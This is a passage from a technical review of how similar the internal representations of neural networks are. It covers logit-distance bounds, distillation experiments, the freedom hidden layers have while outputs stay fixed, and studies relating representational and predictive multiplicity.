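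Width may not be the whole explanation, though. Many narrow networks fell short of the 90% accuracy minimum on the harder tasks. With ten classes, only nine of the 20 networks with 32 neurons per layer reached it, compared with 19 of those with 256. The wider networks that qualified may also have exceeded the minimum by more, and more accurate networks tend to have more similar outputs whatever their width.

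**The logit distance** is simpler and leads to stronger results. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, first centre the logits for each input by subtracting their average, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two networks' centred logits, the distance d is given by

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

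This measure is more sensitive than KL divergence to differences between small probabilities, as an example with two labels shows. Suppose one network gives the less likely label a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a million. The KL divergence is about 0.006, but the squared logit distance is about 24. If the probabilities are one in a million and one in a trillion, the KL divergence falls to about 0.00001, while the squared logit distance rises to about 95.

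A small logit distance always means a small KL divergence, because d² is at least twice the KL divergence. The reverse holds only if probabilities can't become arbitrarily small. If both networks give every label a probability of at least τ for every input, and τ is below 1/3, then

2 KL ≤ d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

The upper bound is too loose to be very useful in practice. If every probability is at least 0.001, the multiplier is about 191,000, so the bound guarantees a squared logit distance below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 0.000005. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must give at least one token a probability of 0.00002 or less. Even if it gave every token a probability of exactly 0.00002, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 for the same guarantee. A better proof couldn't improve the bound much, because its dependence on τ is already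 optimal up to logarithmic factors.

A small logit distance, by contrast, guarantees that the representations are close to a linear match:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

Here μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one network's logits, which is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the m directions along which they can vary. With ten dimensions and a squared logit distance of 1, mean CCA must be at least 0.9 if μ is 1, but the bound guarantees nothing if μ is 0.1. The bound therefore guarantees high similarity only when the difference between the two networks' logits is small compared with the weakest variation within one network. The same bound applies to the label embeddings.

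CCA can still miss a difference between two networks' outputs, because it compares the input embeddings and the label embeddings separately. Doubling every input embedding without changing the label embeddings gives a perfect CCA score for both sets of embeddings, but it doubles the logits and makes the network's predictions more confident.

The 2026 paper therefore also defines a **linear identifiability dissimilarity**. It uses the two networks' label embeddings to calculate the map A that would relate their input embeddings if their outputs were identical. It then measures how far f(x) is from A f′(x), and combines the results over inputs and choices of labels. This dissimilarity is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero, and otherwise

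dissimilarity ≤ √(2m / (k − 1)) × d / σ

where k is the number of labels and σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices L that different choices of labels produce. The bound requires all these matrices to be invertible, a stronger assumption than diversity. The dissimilarity has no fixed maximum and depends on the scale of the embeddings, so its values are hard to compare across datasets.

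These results describe the worst case. Minimising the usual cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution of labels, so a low loss doesn't guarantee linear similarity. Yet some studies have found linearly similar representations in networks trained this way. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else about training, such as its early stages, may be responsible.

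### Choosing which distance to minimise

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a useful test of the theory because researchers can choose which measure of the difference between those outputs the student minimises. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, others the absolute differences between logits, and others the squared differences.

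The experiments used three datasets, each with more classes than the networks' final layer has dimensions. Synth has seven classes of points arranged along spirals, and its networks have two-dimensional final representations. CIFAR-100 has photographs from 100 classes, with 50-dimensional representations. SUB has synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, with ten-dimensional representations. The results below are averages over five teachers per dataset and five students of each type per teacher.

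| Dataset and what the student minimised | Class accuracy | KL divergence | Logit distance | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth, KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.046 | 77.0 | 0.58 |
| Synth, absolute logit differences | 99.9% | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| Synth, squared logit differences | 99.9% | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, KL divergence | 48.0% | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.77 |
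| CIFAR-100, squared logit differences | 49.3% | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 |
| SUB, KL divergence | 92.9% | 0.65 | 373 | 0.42 |
| SUB, absolute logit differences | 92.2% | 0.15 | 34.0 | 0.99 |
| SUB, squared logit differences | 91.9% | 0.17 | 32.0 | 0.99 |

Within each dataset, the students had almost the same accuracy, but those trained on logits had final representations much more like the teacher's. The comparison is clearest on CIFAR-100 because all three types of student had about the same KL divergence from the teacher. The students trained on logits still had a mean CCA about 0.25 higher.

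The Synth and SUB results are harder to interpret because the students trained to minimise KL divergence ended up with a higher KL divergence than the students trained on logits. Some of the difference in the KL-trained students' representations may therefore arise because they minimised their objective poorly, and might not be possible at a very small KL divergence.

The SUB experiment also tested whether a particular feature survived distillation. Each image has one of 33 altered attributes, such as a certain crest colour, and the teachers learned to encode both the attribute and the class. The researchers then tested whether linear probes (linear classifiers trained on a network's frozen activations) could identify the attribute from the final layer.

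Probes were 92% accurate on the teachers, 72% to 75% accurate on the students trained on logits, and only 5.5% accurate on the students trained on KL divergence, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Yet the KL-trained students classified slightly more accurately than their teachers, at 92.9% versus 91.5%. A network can therefore match another's accuracy while lacking almost all the linearly readable information the other encodes about a feature.

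Another bound explains why matching logits helps preserve such features. If a linear probe can read a concept's probabilities from the teacher's final layer, some linear probe on the student's final layer can reproduce them with a KL divergence of at most ½c²d². Here d is the logit distance between teacher and student, and c depends on how the teacher's probe weights combine its label embeddings. In SUB, 33 logits come from only ten activations, so any change in the teacher's final layer also changes its logits. Once the likely classes are right, much of the remaining information about the attribute is probably in the logits of unlikely classes, which have little effect on KL divergence.

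Preserving attribute information takes more dimensions in the final layer. When Nielsen and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in the SUB students' final layers, students trained on KL divergence needed only three to match the teacher's class accuracy, while those trained on logits needed at least six. Probes identified attributes poorly in the KL students at every size up to ten dimensions.

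Matching logits is also less attractive if the teacher's scores for unlikely classes are mostly noise, because the student will copy the noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models, even though their large vocabularies make them more likely than most image classifiers to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

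## How much hidden layers can vary while outputs stay the same

Even when two networks have identical outputs, their last hidden layers can differ by an invertible linear map, and a small calculation shows how much such a map can change. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no non-linear step. Writing each table of weights row by row, with a semicolon between rows, its weights are

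W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 2]

The hidden layer copies the input, and the output is the first input plus twice the second. Now insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers:

Q = [2 1; 1 1] and Q⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

The new weights are QW₁ = [2 1; 1 1] and W₂Q⁻¹ = [−1 3].

| Input | Original hidden activations | New hidden activations | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 |
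| B = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| C = (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 |

The cosine similarity between B and C is −0.71 in the original hidden layer and +0.71 in the new one. The two networks therefore have very different representational similarity matrices (RSMs), although they produce the same output for every possible input.

### Four kinds of solution

Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all pairs of weight matrices that minimise the squared training error of a two-layer linear network, provided the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. These pairs form the solution manifold. The weights can vary continuously along it, changing the hidden layer while the outputs on the training data stay the same.

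How much the hidden layer can vary without changing the outputs depends on the inputs. Suppose a network has three inputs and must output four times the first. The second input varies in the training data but doesn't affect the correct answer, and the third is always zero. In every solution, the hidden layer must carry the first input. It can also carry the second, as long as the output weights cancel it. The training data doesn't constrain how the network responds to the third.

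Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what each minimises besides the training error. "Size" here means the sum of squared entries.

| Solution type | What it also minimises | RSM on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of the output weights | Determined by the data |
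| Minimum weight norm | Size of all the weights | Determined by the data |

In a least-squares solution, the third input has no effect on the output, because any response to it would enlarge W₂W₁ without reducing the training error. But this restricts only the product W₂W₁, so the hidden layer can vary as much on the training data as in the general case.

Minimising the size of each part separately removes that freedom, because carrying the second input into the hidden layer would enlarge the first table of weights for no benefit. It also fixes the scale. With one hidden neuron, an incoming weight of a requires an outgoing weight of 4/a, so the total size, a² + 16/a², is 17 when a is 1 or 4 but only 8 when a is 2. With several neurons, a rotation leaves the total size unchanged, so the individual neurons can still vary even though the RSM cannot.

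The two minimum-norm types usually have different RSMs. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a network that received a random input vector for each of 16 items and had to output the item's place in a hierarchy, for example that a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar activations. The minimum-weight-norm RSM reflected both the hierarchy and chance similarities between the input vectors. Braun and colleagues also found a general solution whose hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant.

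This freedom can make standard comparisons misleading. Braun and colleagues took random walks along the solution manifold and compared the networks they passed through. Representational similarity analysis scores fluctuated unpredictably when at least one network had a free RSM, even if both networks computed the same function, but stayed constant between minimum-norm solutions. How well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

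### Why only some kinds of robustness fix the RSM

Good predictions on new data cannot single out an RSM in a linear network. Test error depends only on the outputs, and therefore only on W₂W₁, which stays the same when Q and Q⁻¹ are inserted. The same is true of robustness to input noise. Independent noise of variance σ² in every input raises the expected loss by

½σ² ‖W₂W₁‖_F²

This favours least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers can still be almost arbitrary.

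Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. An error in W₁ passes through W₂, so large output weights amplify it. An error in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations, so large activations amplify it. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the expected loss grows with the size of the hidden activations plus the size of the output weights. Minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same RSM.

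A single hidden neuron can multiply its input by four with weights of 2 and 2, or with weights of 8 and ½. Both networks have the same test error and sensitivity to input noise. But if each weight has independent noise with a small variance σ², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about 8σ² in the first network and 64σ² in the second.

Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for this kind of robustness, for example from training methods that favour small weights, could explain why separate networks sometimes develop similar representations. They present this as a bias of particular systems, not a general rule.

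### Elephants in a digit classifier

No comparable formula exists for non-linear networks in general, so Braun and colleagues used demonstrations instead. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on the MNIST digits, using ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together as one picture, looked like two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

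The demonstration shows that a set of class predictions does little to constrain a wide hidden layer. But the probabilities and the predictions for new images could still change, so the function may not have stayed the same. Braun and colleagues therefore also used transformations that preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly.

| Transformation | Change to the weights | Effect on the RSM |
|---|---|---|
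| Permutation | Two neurons swap places, along with their weights | None |
| Rescaling | Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by α > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by α | Multiplies the neuron's contribution by α² |
| Duplication | Copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | Doubles the neuron's contribution |
| Unused neuron | Add a neuron with any incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | Adds a new contribution |
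| Unobserved input directions | Change first-layer weights on directions absent from the data | None on the data |

The first four preserve the output for every possible input, but the last preserves it only on the data. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weights have no effect until an image has a bright pixel there. The effects on the RSM follow from the dot product, which makes the similarity between two images a sum with one term per neuron.

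Braun and colleagues applied these transformations, apart from permutation, to eight trained digit classifiers. None raised the test error when there was almost no noise. When noise was added to the weights, accuracy fell faster with rescaling, duplication or unused neurons than in the original networks, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out. When noise was added to the inputs, only the changes on unobserved directions did harm. This matches the pattern in the linear theory.

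In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to networks with one non-linear hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of function-preserving changes alters the activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features (here, the activations of single neurons), or by reversing these steps.

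One example is XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two properties is present. Training produced six different two-neuron ReLU solutions, which fell into two families. RSMs from different families were almost uncorrelated. The researchers then took a neuron from a solution in one family and added it, as an unused neuron, to a solution in the other. After they duplicated this neuron and scaled up both copies, the modified network's RSM closely resembled that of the first family, while its outputs stayed exactly the same.

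As the hidden layer gets wider, the range of RSMs compatible with one function grows until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function. If there are few test images compared with the number of pixels in each, a wide enough network can compute the same function with an RSM whose correlation with any chosen RSM, even one from brain recordings, is arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For P images, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough, which is 44 for ten images and 4,949 for 100.

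Choosing the weights with the smallest norm can also remove this freedom. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet, all minimum-weight-norm networks that compute the same function have the same RSM, whatever their width. Unused neurons contribute nothing to this RSM, and each remaining feature's influence on it depends on how much that feature contributes to the output.

### Testing whether every difference affects some prediction

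The apple example with an unused roundness neuron suggested that Heljakka and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that any representational multiplicity means the networks would disagree on some potential input. Unused neurons can be counterexamples even under the paper's definition of multiplicity, which ignores linear transformations such as permutation and rescaling.

Suppose two networks have 40 hidden neurons each and make identical predictions on every input. Both compute their output from the same ten neurons, and each has 30 other neurons that don't affect the output and are unrelated to those in the other network. Heljakka and colleagues measure similarity by averaging the 20 highest SVCCA correlations. If all the neurons have similar variance and there are plenty of inputs, ten of these correlations are 1 and the other ten are close to 0, so the average is about 0.5.

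An unused neuron is not a feature by the causal standard of Barez and colleagues. But neurons can cancel one another. Two identical neurons with outgoing weights of +5 and −5 together contribute nothing to the output, yet removing either one changes it. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that both mattered.

A better defence of the claim is that these cases depend on exact coincidences, such as an outgoing weight of precisely zero. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites a result that for almost all weights in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. The claim is therefore almost always true for two such networks of the same width. This may have little practical importance, though, because an outgoing weight of 0.0001 changes the function, but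 perhaps never by enough to change a predicted class.

With a second hidden layer, the claim can fail without any such coincidence. The second layer receives only positive numbers or zeros from the first, so a neuron with positive incoming weights is never switched off and simply computes a weighted sum. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that such a neuron can compensate when another neuron reverses the condition under which it is active. For example, let h₁ and h₂ be the first-layer activations. Network 1 computes its output as

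ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₁ + 3h₂)

and network 2 computes it as

ReLU(h₂ − h₁) + ReLU(2h₁ + 2h₂)

| (h₁, h₂) | Second layer, network 1 | Second layer, network 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) | 8 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 6) | (0, 8) | 8 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 10) | (2, 8) | 10 |

The outputs agree for all non-negative h₁ and h₂, but no linear map relates the second layers, because (0, 8) and (0, 10) point in the same direction in network 1 and the corresponding activations in network 2 do not. Every neuron contributes to the output, and if the weights of network 1 change slightly, network 2 can be adjusted slightly to match. The theorem about final layers does not rule this out, because a single output cannot determine two neurons.

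### When later layers preserve distances

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) seems to point the other way. It proves that if training determines a network's outputs, its intermediate layers can be nearly identifiable up to a rigid transformation, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift.

The proof splits each network in two after the layer of interest. The later layers must be smooth and injective, meaning that different activations never lead to the same output. They must also nearly preserve distances, stretching or shrinking the distance between nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L. The activations must fill a convex region, which has no holes or dents.

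Under these conditions, one can follow an activation in the first network forward to the shared output, then work backwards through the second network's later layers to the matching activation there. Each half of this route changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole route changes them by at most (1 + L)². A map that changes distances so little must be close to a rigid one. The remaining error is at most

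c_D √(2L + L²) × Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between two activations and c_D depends only on the number of dimensions, D.

This theorem differs from the counterexamples in its assumption about the later layers. An unused neuron violates injectivity because its activation can change without changing the output. The two-layer example also violates it because the output adds two activations into one number. Rescaling a neuron or inserting a stretching Q can keep the later layers injective, but only with a large L. Nelson and colleagues assume limits on how later layers discard or rescale information, while Braun and colleagues describe what can happen without those limits.

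Many classifiers do not meet the condition, because a wide layer with few classes, as in Mutlu's digit classifier, can vary without changing the output scores. Nelson and colleagues therefore use the last hidden layer as the output for classifiers and language models. However, training determines that layer only up to a linear map, and any stretching in the map would add to the distortion.

The bound is also very loose. In three dimensions, c_D is about 18.8, so the bound is below Δ only if the later layers change distances by less than about 0.14%. If they change distances by 1%, the bound is about 2.7Δ, which is too large to be useful. The constant c_D does not get smaller in higher dimensions.

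Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test but argue that common training techniques, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), push networks towards it. They also tested the predicted trend on MNIST with pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Each compressed image consisted of two numbers, and they controlled how far the decoder could distort distances. As the measured distortion approached zero, the error remaining after the best rigid alignment also approached zero.

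The researchers also found partial support in larger networks. For two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their inputs, the average error after rigid alignment was 10–11% of Δ. A general linear map reduced the error to 4–5%, so stretching, which a rigid map cannot correct, accounted for much of the remaining difference. Errors on new data may be higher, because the researchers measured these on the models' training data.

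### Possible solutions and trained solutions

The solution manifold includes every solution, even those that training is unlikely to find. When Braun and colleagues trained their digit classifier in the ordinary way from small starting weights, its RSM reflected the task, and the elephants appeared only after the researchers searched for them.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives an extreme example of this gap in a simplified model built around a deep linear network. Most solutions with the lowest possible loss have representations that do not match between networks. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, finds only solutions in which every pair of layers from two networks matches, apart from a rotation. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data.

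*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which also presents this theorem, adds that weight decay leads to representations that are not universal in this sense. This is compatible with the finding that minimising the weights fixes the RSM, because the minimum-weight-norm RSM depends on the statistics of the inputs. Two networks trained on different data could therefore have different RSMs, even though each RSM is fixed.

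The effect of width also shows why possible variation is a poor guide to the variation that training produces. Theiss and colleagues proved that wider layers allow a larger range of RSMs, but in experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks learned more similar final representations. Training still leaves some variation, as Mehrer and colleagues found in ten image classifiers.

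## How differences in features track differences in predictions

Two classifiers could in principle have very different hidden layers and still give the same answers, so it is an empirical question whether equally accurate networks with less similar representations also disagree more about individual inputs. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) made what they believed was the first attempt to measure this connection in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*.

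### Two formulas and 560 training runs

To measure predictive multiplicity, the researchers calculate how much the networks' predictions vary for each input, then average over inputs:

PM(S, H) = average over inputs x in S of √Var{h(x)}

Here S is a set of inputs, H is a set of equally accurate networks, h(x) is one network's prediction for x, and Var is the variance across the networks. Suppose three networks give one picture probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 of showing an apple, and all give a second picture a probability of 0.1. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0, so PM is 0.07, although all three networks call the first picture an apple and the second not an apple. (The paper doesn't specify whether h(x) is a probability or a predicted class. This example assumes a probability.)

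For representational multiplicity, they compare the same layer in two networks:

RM(S, f₁, f₂) = −(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₂₀) / 20

where ρ₁ to ρ₂₀ are the 20 largest SVCCA correlations. The minus sign makes RM higher when the layers are less similar. With ten networks, the final figure is the mean over all 45 pairs. Using only the 20 best-matched directions could hide differences elsewhere in the layer, but the researchers report that these directions covered almost all the variance.

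The experiment used four collections of small images: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, SVHN house numbers, and CIFAR-9, which is CIFAR-10 without the frogs. Every network had four convolutional layers, a layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. The researchers compared the networks' features at both the last convolutional layer and the 512-neuron layer.

One set of runs used seven learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.003, with a batch size of 64. The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. The other set used seven batch sizes, from 8 to 512, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Training with ten seeds per setting produced 140 networks per dataset and 560 in total.

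The researchers first found the highest test accuracy that every setting could reach, then stopped each run at that level. That accuracy was about 98% on MNIST, 93–94% on Fashion-MNIST, 89–91% on SVHN and 64–71% on CIFAR-9. Accuracy varied most among the Fashion-MNIST learning-rate runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, compared with at most 0.7 points in the other sets of runs.

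### Strong across learning rates, weak across batch sizes

The researchers then measured predictive multiplicity on ordinary test images and on images they had flipped horizontally, pixelated or recoloured. The table shows the correlation between SVCCA similarity and predictive multiplicity on the altered images. A negative value means settings with less similar representations tended to have more varied predictions.

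| Dataset | Learning rates: flipped | Pixelated | Recoloured | Batch sizes: flipped | Pixelated | Recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.75 | −0.87 | −0.77 |
| CIFAR-9 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.61 |
| SVHN | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.42 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| MNIST | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.48 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Across learning rates, every correlation was between −0.93 and −0.99. Across batch sizes, the correlations were all weaker, and they disappeared or slightly reversed for pixelated and recoloured images from SVHN and MNIST.

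Each correlation is computed from only seven points, one per setting. For seven independent points, a correlation of −0.985 has a 95% confidence interval of about −1.00 to −0.90, so the learning-rate results are unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of −0.6 has an interval of about −0.93 to +0.28. Only two of the 12 batch-size correlations, both for Fashion-MNIST, would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

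In the 512-neuron layer, average SVCCA similarity also varied much less across batch sizes (by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the dataset) than across learning rates (by 0.17 to 0.45). Random variation between runs could easily hide a relation over such a narrow range. Heljakka and colleagues give this explanation for MNIST, but it doesn't account for all the differences between datasets, because Fashion-MNIST had a narrower range than CIFAR-9 and yet stronger correlations.

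A more serious problem with the learning-rate results is that both kinds of multiplicity tended to fall with the learning rate. The correlations therefore show that the learning rate affects both, but not that pairs of networks trained at the same rate disagree more when their layers are less similar. The researchers could have tested this with the 45 pairs at each setting, but they correlated only the averages.

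### The thousand images with the least disagreement

Predictive multiplicity takes less computation than representational multiplicity because it needs only the networks' outputs. To test whether representations add any information, Heljakka and colleagues took 10,000 images from CIFAR-9 and 26,000 from SVHN. From each set, they selected the 1,000 images with the lowest predictive multiplicity, then measured both kinds of multiplicity on those images for every training setting.

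Representational multiplicity measured on the 1,000 images closely tracked predictive multiplicity on the full collection, while predictive multiplicity measured on the same 1,000 images did not. The researchers concluded that representational multiplicity contains information that predictive multiplicity on the same sample lacks.

The selection of images put the predictive measure at a severe disadvantage. Suppose the networks trained at one learning rate give conflicting answers on 10% of 10,000 images, and those trained at another do so on 20%. At least 7,000 images then produce no conflict at either rate. If we choose 1,000 of those, the measured disagreement is zero for both rates, even though one rate produces twice as much disagreement overall. A measure based on predicted probabilities would give values close to zero instead of exactly zero. The researchers then rescaled each measure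 relative to its largest value, which would magnify any small fluctuations.

A random sample would have been a much stronger baseline. Predictive multiplicity on CIFAR-9 ranged from roughly 0.03 to 0.06 across learning rates. Even if the values for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 1,000 random images would have a standard error of only about 0.003. The selected sample also has no practical use for prediction, because finding it requires first measuring predictive multiplicity on the full collection.

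Heljakka and colleagues did not use representational multiplicity to choose the images, and they present the test only as proof that such a sample can exist. It does show this, but the learning rate would probably have passed the same test, because it also rises with disagreement on the full collection. Comparing logits would also have been a fairer alternative, because logits can differ widely even when the probabilities are almost identical.

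### Images that equally good networks classify differently

Averages over a whole dataset don't show which images equally accurate networks classify differently. Heljakka and colleagues therefore ranked images by how much their predicted classes varied across training runs, and displayed the top 16 from each dataset. They call this confabulation analysis because the choice of class for these images seems arbitrary, even if an individual network is confident in it. The ranking differs from a confusion matrix, which shows the classes that a single network mixes up.

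The researchers suggest that some of these images may be too ambiguous to classify, and that a network forced to learn their labels could be learning noise. This is plausible for an illegible house number but less convincing for CIFAR-9, where the networks stopped at 64–71% accuracy and further training might have resolved many of the disagreements.

Predictions alone can't show whether networks represent an image differently. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) tests this with a similarity score for each input. It compares three pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers, all six of which differ only in their starting weights. Images with low similarity scores were more likely to receive different predictions from at least two of the six networks.

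### Tests that change only the seed

The output test in the ReSi benchmark compares networks that differ only in their seeds, which the 2022 study did not do. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of network design and dataset, then calculated the rank correlation, across pairs of networks, between representational similarity and the difference in output probabilities. The signs in this table are reversed from the previous one, so a positive value means that less similar layers go with larger output differences.

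| Similarity measure | GraphSAGE, a graph network | BERT, film reviews | ResNet18, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

These results support a much weaker relation between representations and predictions than the learning-rate results do. For ResNet18, a correlation of 0.30 means CKA accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranking of output differences. Each figure also depends on only ten networks. The benchmark doesn't match the networks' accuracies exactly, though training with the same settings usually keeps them close.

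*From Layers to Networks* (2026) points out that the test compares only last hidden layers, which feed directly into the classifier. The correlations could be lower for earlier layers, because later layers can remove differences between them.

The benchmark's results also conflict with one of Heljakka and colleagues' findings. They tried CKA as an alternative to SVCCA, saw no correlation with predictive multiplicity and left it out of their analysis. They did not report the figures. In the benchmark, CKA is more clearly related to output differences than SVCCA is for the graph network and ResNet18, and about as clearly related for BERT.

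One possible reason for the 2022 result is that CKA depends mostly on high-variance directions, which equally accurate classifiers may largely share. CCA-based measures can be more sensitive to the seed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) shows this with five pairs of BERT models that differ only in their seeds. With projection-weighted CCA, which gives some directions more weight, changing the seed could make more difference than even a large change in layer depth. With CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model.

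A measure that is more sensitive to the seed is not necessarily more accurate. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa on small text-classification datasets. Some runs failed to learn the task, probably because their weights barely moved from the shared pretrained values. If so, representations from failed runs should be more alike than those from successful runs. CKA and Procrustes showed this pattern, but SVCCA did not in the lower layers. A relation that appears with SVCCA but not with CKA therefore needs confirmation from a third measure.

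Du and Nguyen also examined when different measures of instability agree. For each training method and dataset, they resampled groups from ten networks 1,000 times and correlated the measures across groups. The measures agreed more when the networks' performance varied more, with correlations of 0.73 for BERT and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Representational and predictive measures may therefore agree least for equally accurate networks, whose performance varies little. However, the resampling could exaggerate the agreement if the calculation included pairs of a network with itself, which are perfectly stable by every measure.

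Mutlu's digit classifiers are more closely matched in accuracy, and they only partly support a relation between differences in features and differences in predictions. In a follow-up with five pairs of networks, Mutlu replaced the usual ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. After 50,000 updates on the same final data, the average representational difference (one minus the average CKA of two layers) was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU. Disagreement was also lower with LeakyReLU, at 1.4% compared with 2.6%. But the average accuracy gap within pairs was smaller too, at 0.13 percentage points compared with 0.58, which could explain part of the drop in disagreement.

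Networks can also make the same prediction by relying on different parts of the input. Apicella and colleagues compared attribution maps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, for pairs of networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the starting weights usually caused the most disagreement in predictions, and it also generally produced the least overlap between the parts of the input that scored highest. On images, the overlap depended much less on what the researchers varied. Attribution maps don't show how a network's layers represent the input, so this is only indirect evidence about representations.

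### Forcing hidden layers apart

All of these studies observe differences that arise during ordinary training. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) deliberately changed the representations and measured the effect on predictions. They trained one ResNet34 classifier on CIFAR-10, then trained a second that was penalized whenever a linear map could predict its activations at a chosen layer from those of the first. This made the two representations almost completely dissimilar by CKA at intermediate layers, but early and late layers remained more alike.

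To compare the networks' mistakes, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two networks agree on an image if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. Kappa was 0.52 for two independently trained networks, and 0.44 to 0.46 when the second network had the penalty, depending on the layer. The second network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.7% to between 94.3% and 94.6%.

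At these accuracies, exactly one of the two networks is right on about 4.8% of images when kappa is 0.52, and on about 5.6% when it is 0.44. Making a hidden layer far less similar therefore changed the networks' mistakes only slightly. Wald and colleagues found that combining the two networks' predictions gave slightly higher accuracy than combining those of two independently trained networks, which suggests that the new differences were useful.

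### Similar layers, different answers

Representations can also become more similar while predictions become less similar. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained on deliberately altered images so that small changes to an image are less likely to change the prediction. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar last hidden layers according to four measures, including CKA and Procrustes, but their predictions on unaltered images agreed less often.

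These networks were not matched for accuracy. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which leaves more room for disagreement. But low similarity on particular images did not explain the disagreement. For the most robust networks, similarity was higher on images where predictions differed than on images where they matched, according to three of the four measures. The fourth, Jaccard similarity, was lower where predictions differed, but typically by less than one shared neighbour out of ten.

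The researchers then replaced each network's final layer with a new linear classifier trained on the frozen activations. The new classifiers were less accurate than the original networks but agreed with one another more often. Much of the original disagreement must therefore have come from the final layer, which a comparison of hidden activations leaves out. Researchers can check for this in other networks by retraining the final layers the same way before attributing disagreement to different features.

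## Which training conditions make networks more or less alike

The learning rate affects how alike equally accurate networks are, and the task, the order of the training data and the size of the network may matter too. A single change can make networks more alike in how their activations change over time but less alike in their weights. Some changes raise a similarity score without making the networks more alike.

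### Harder tasks for recurrent networks

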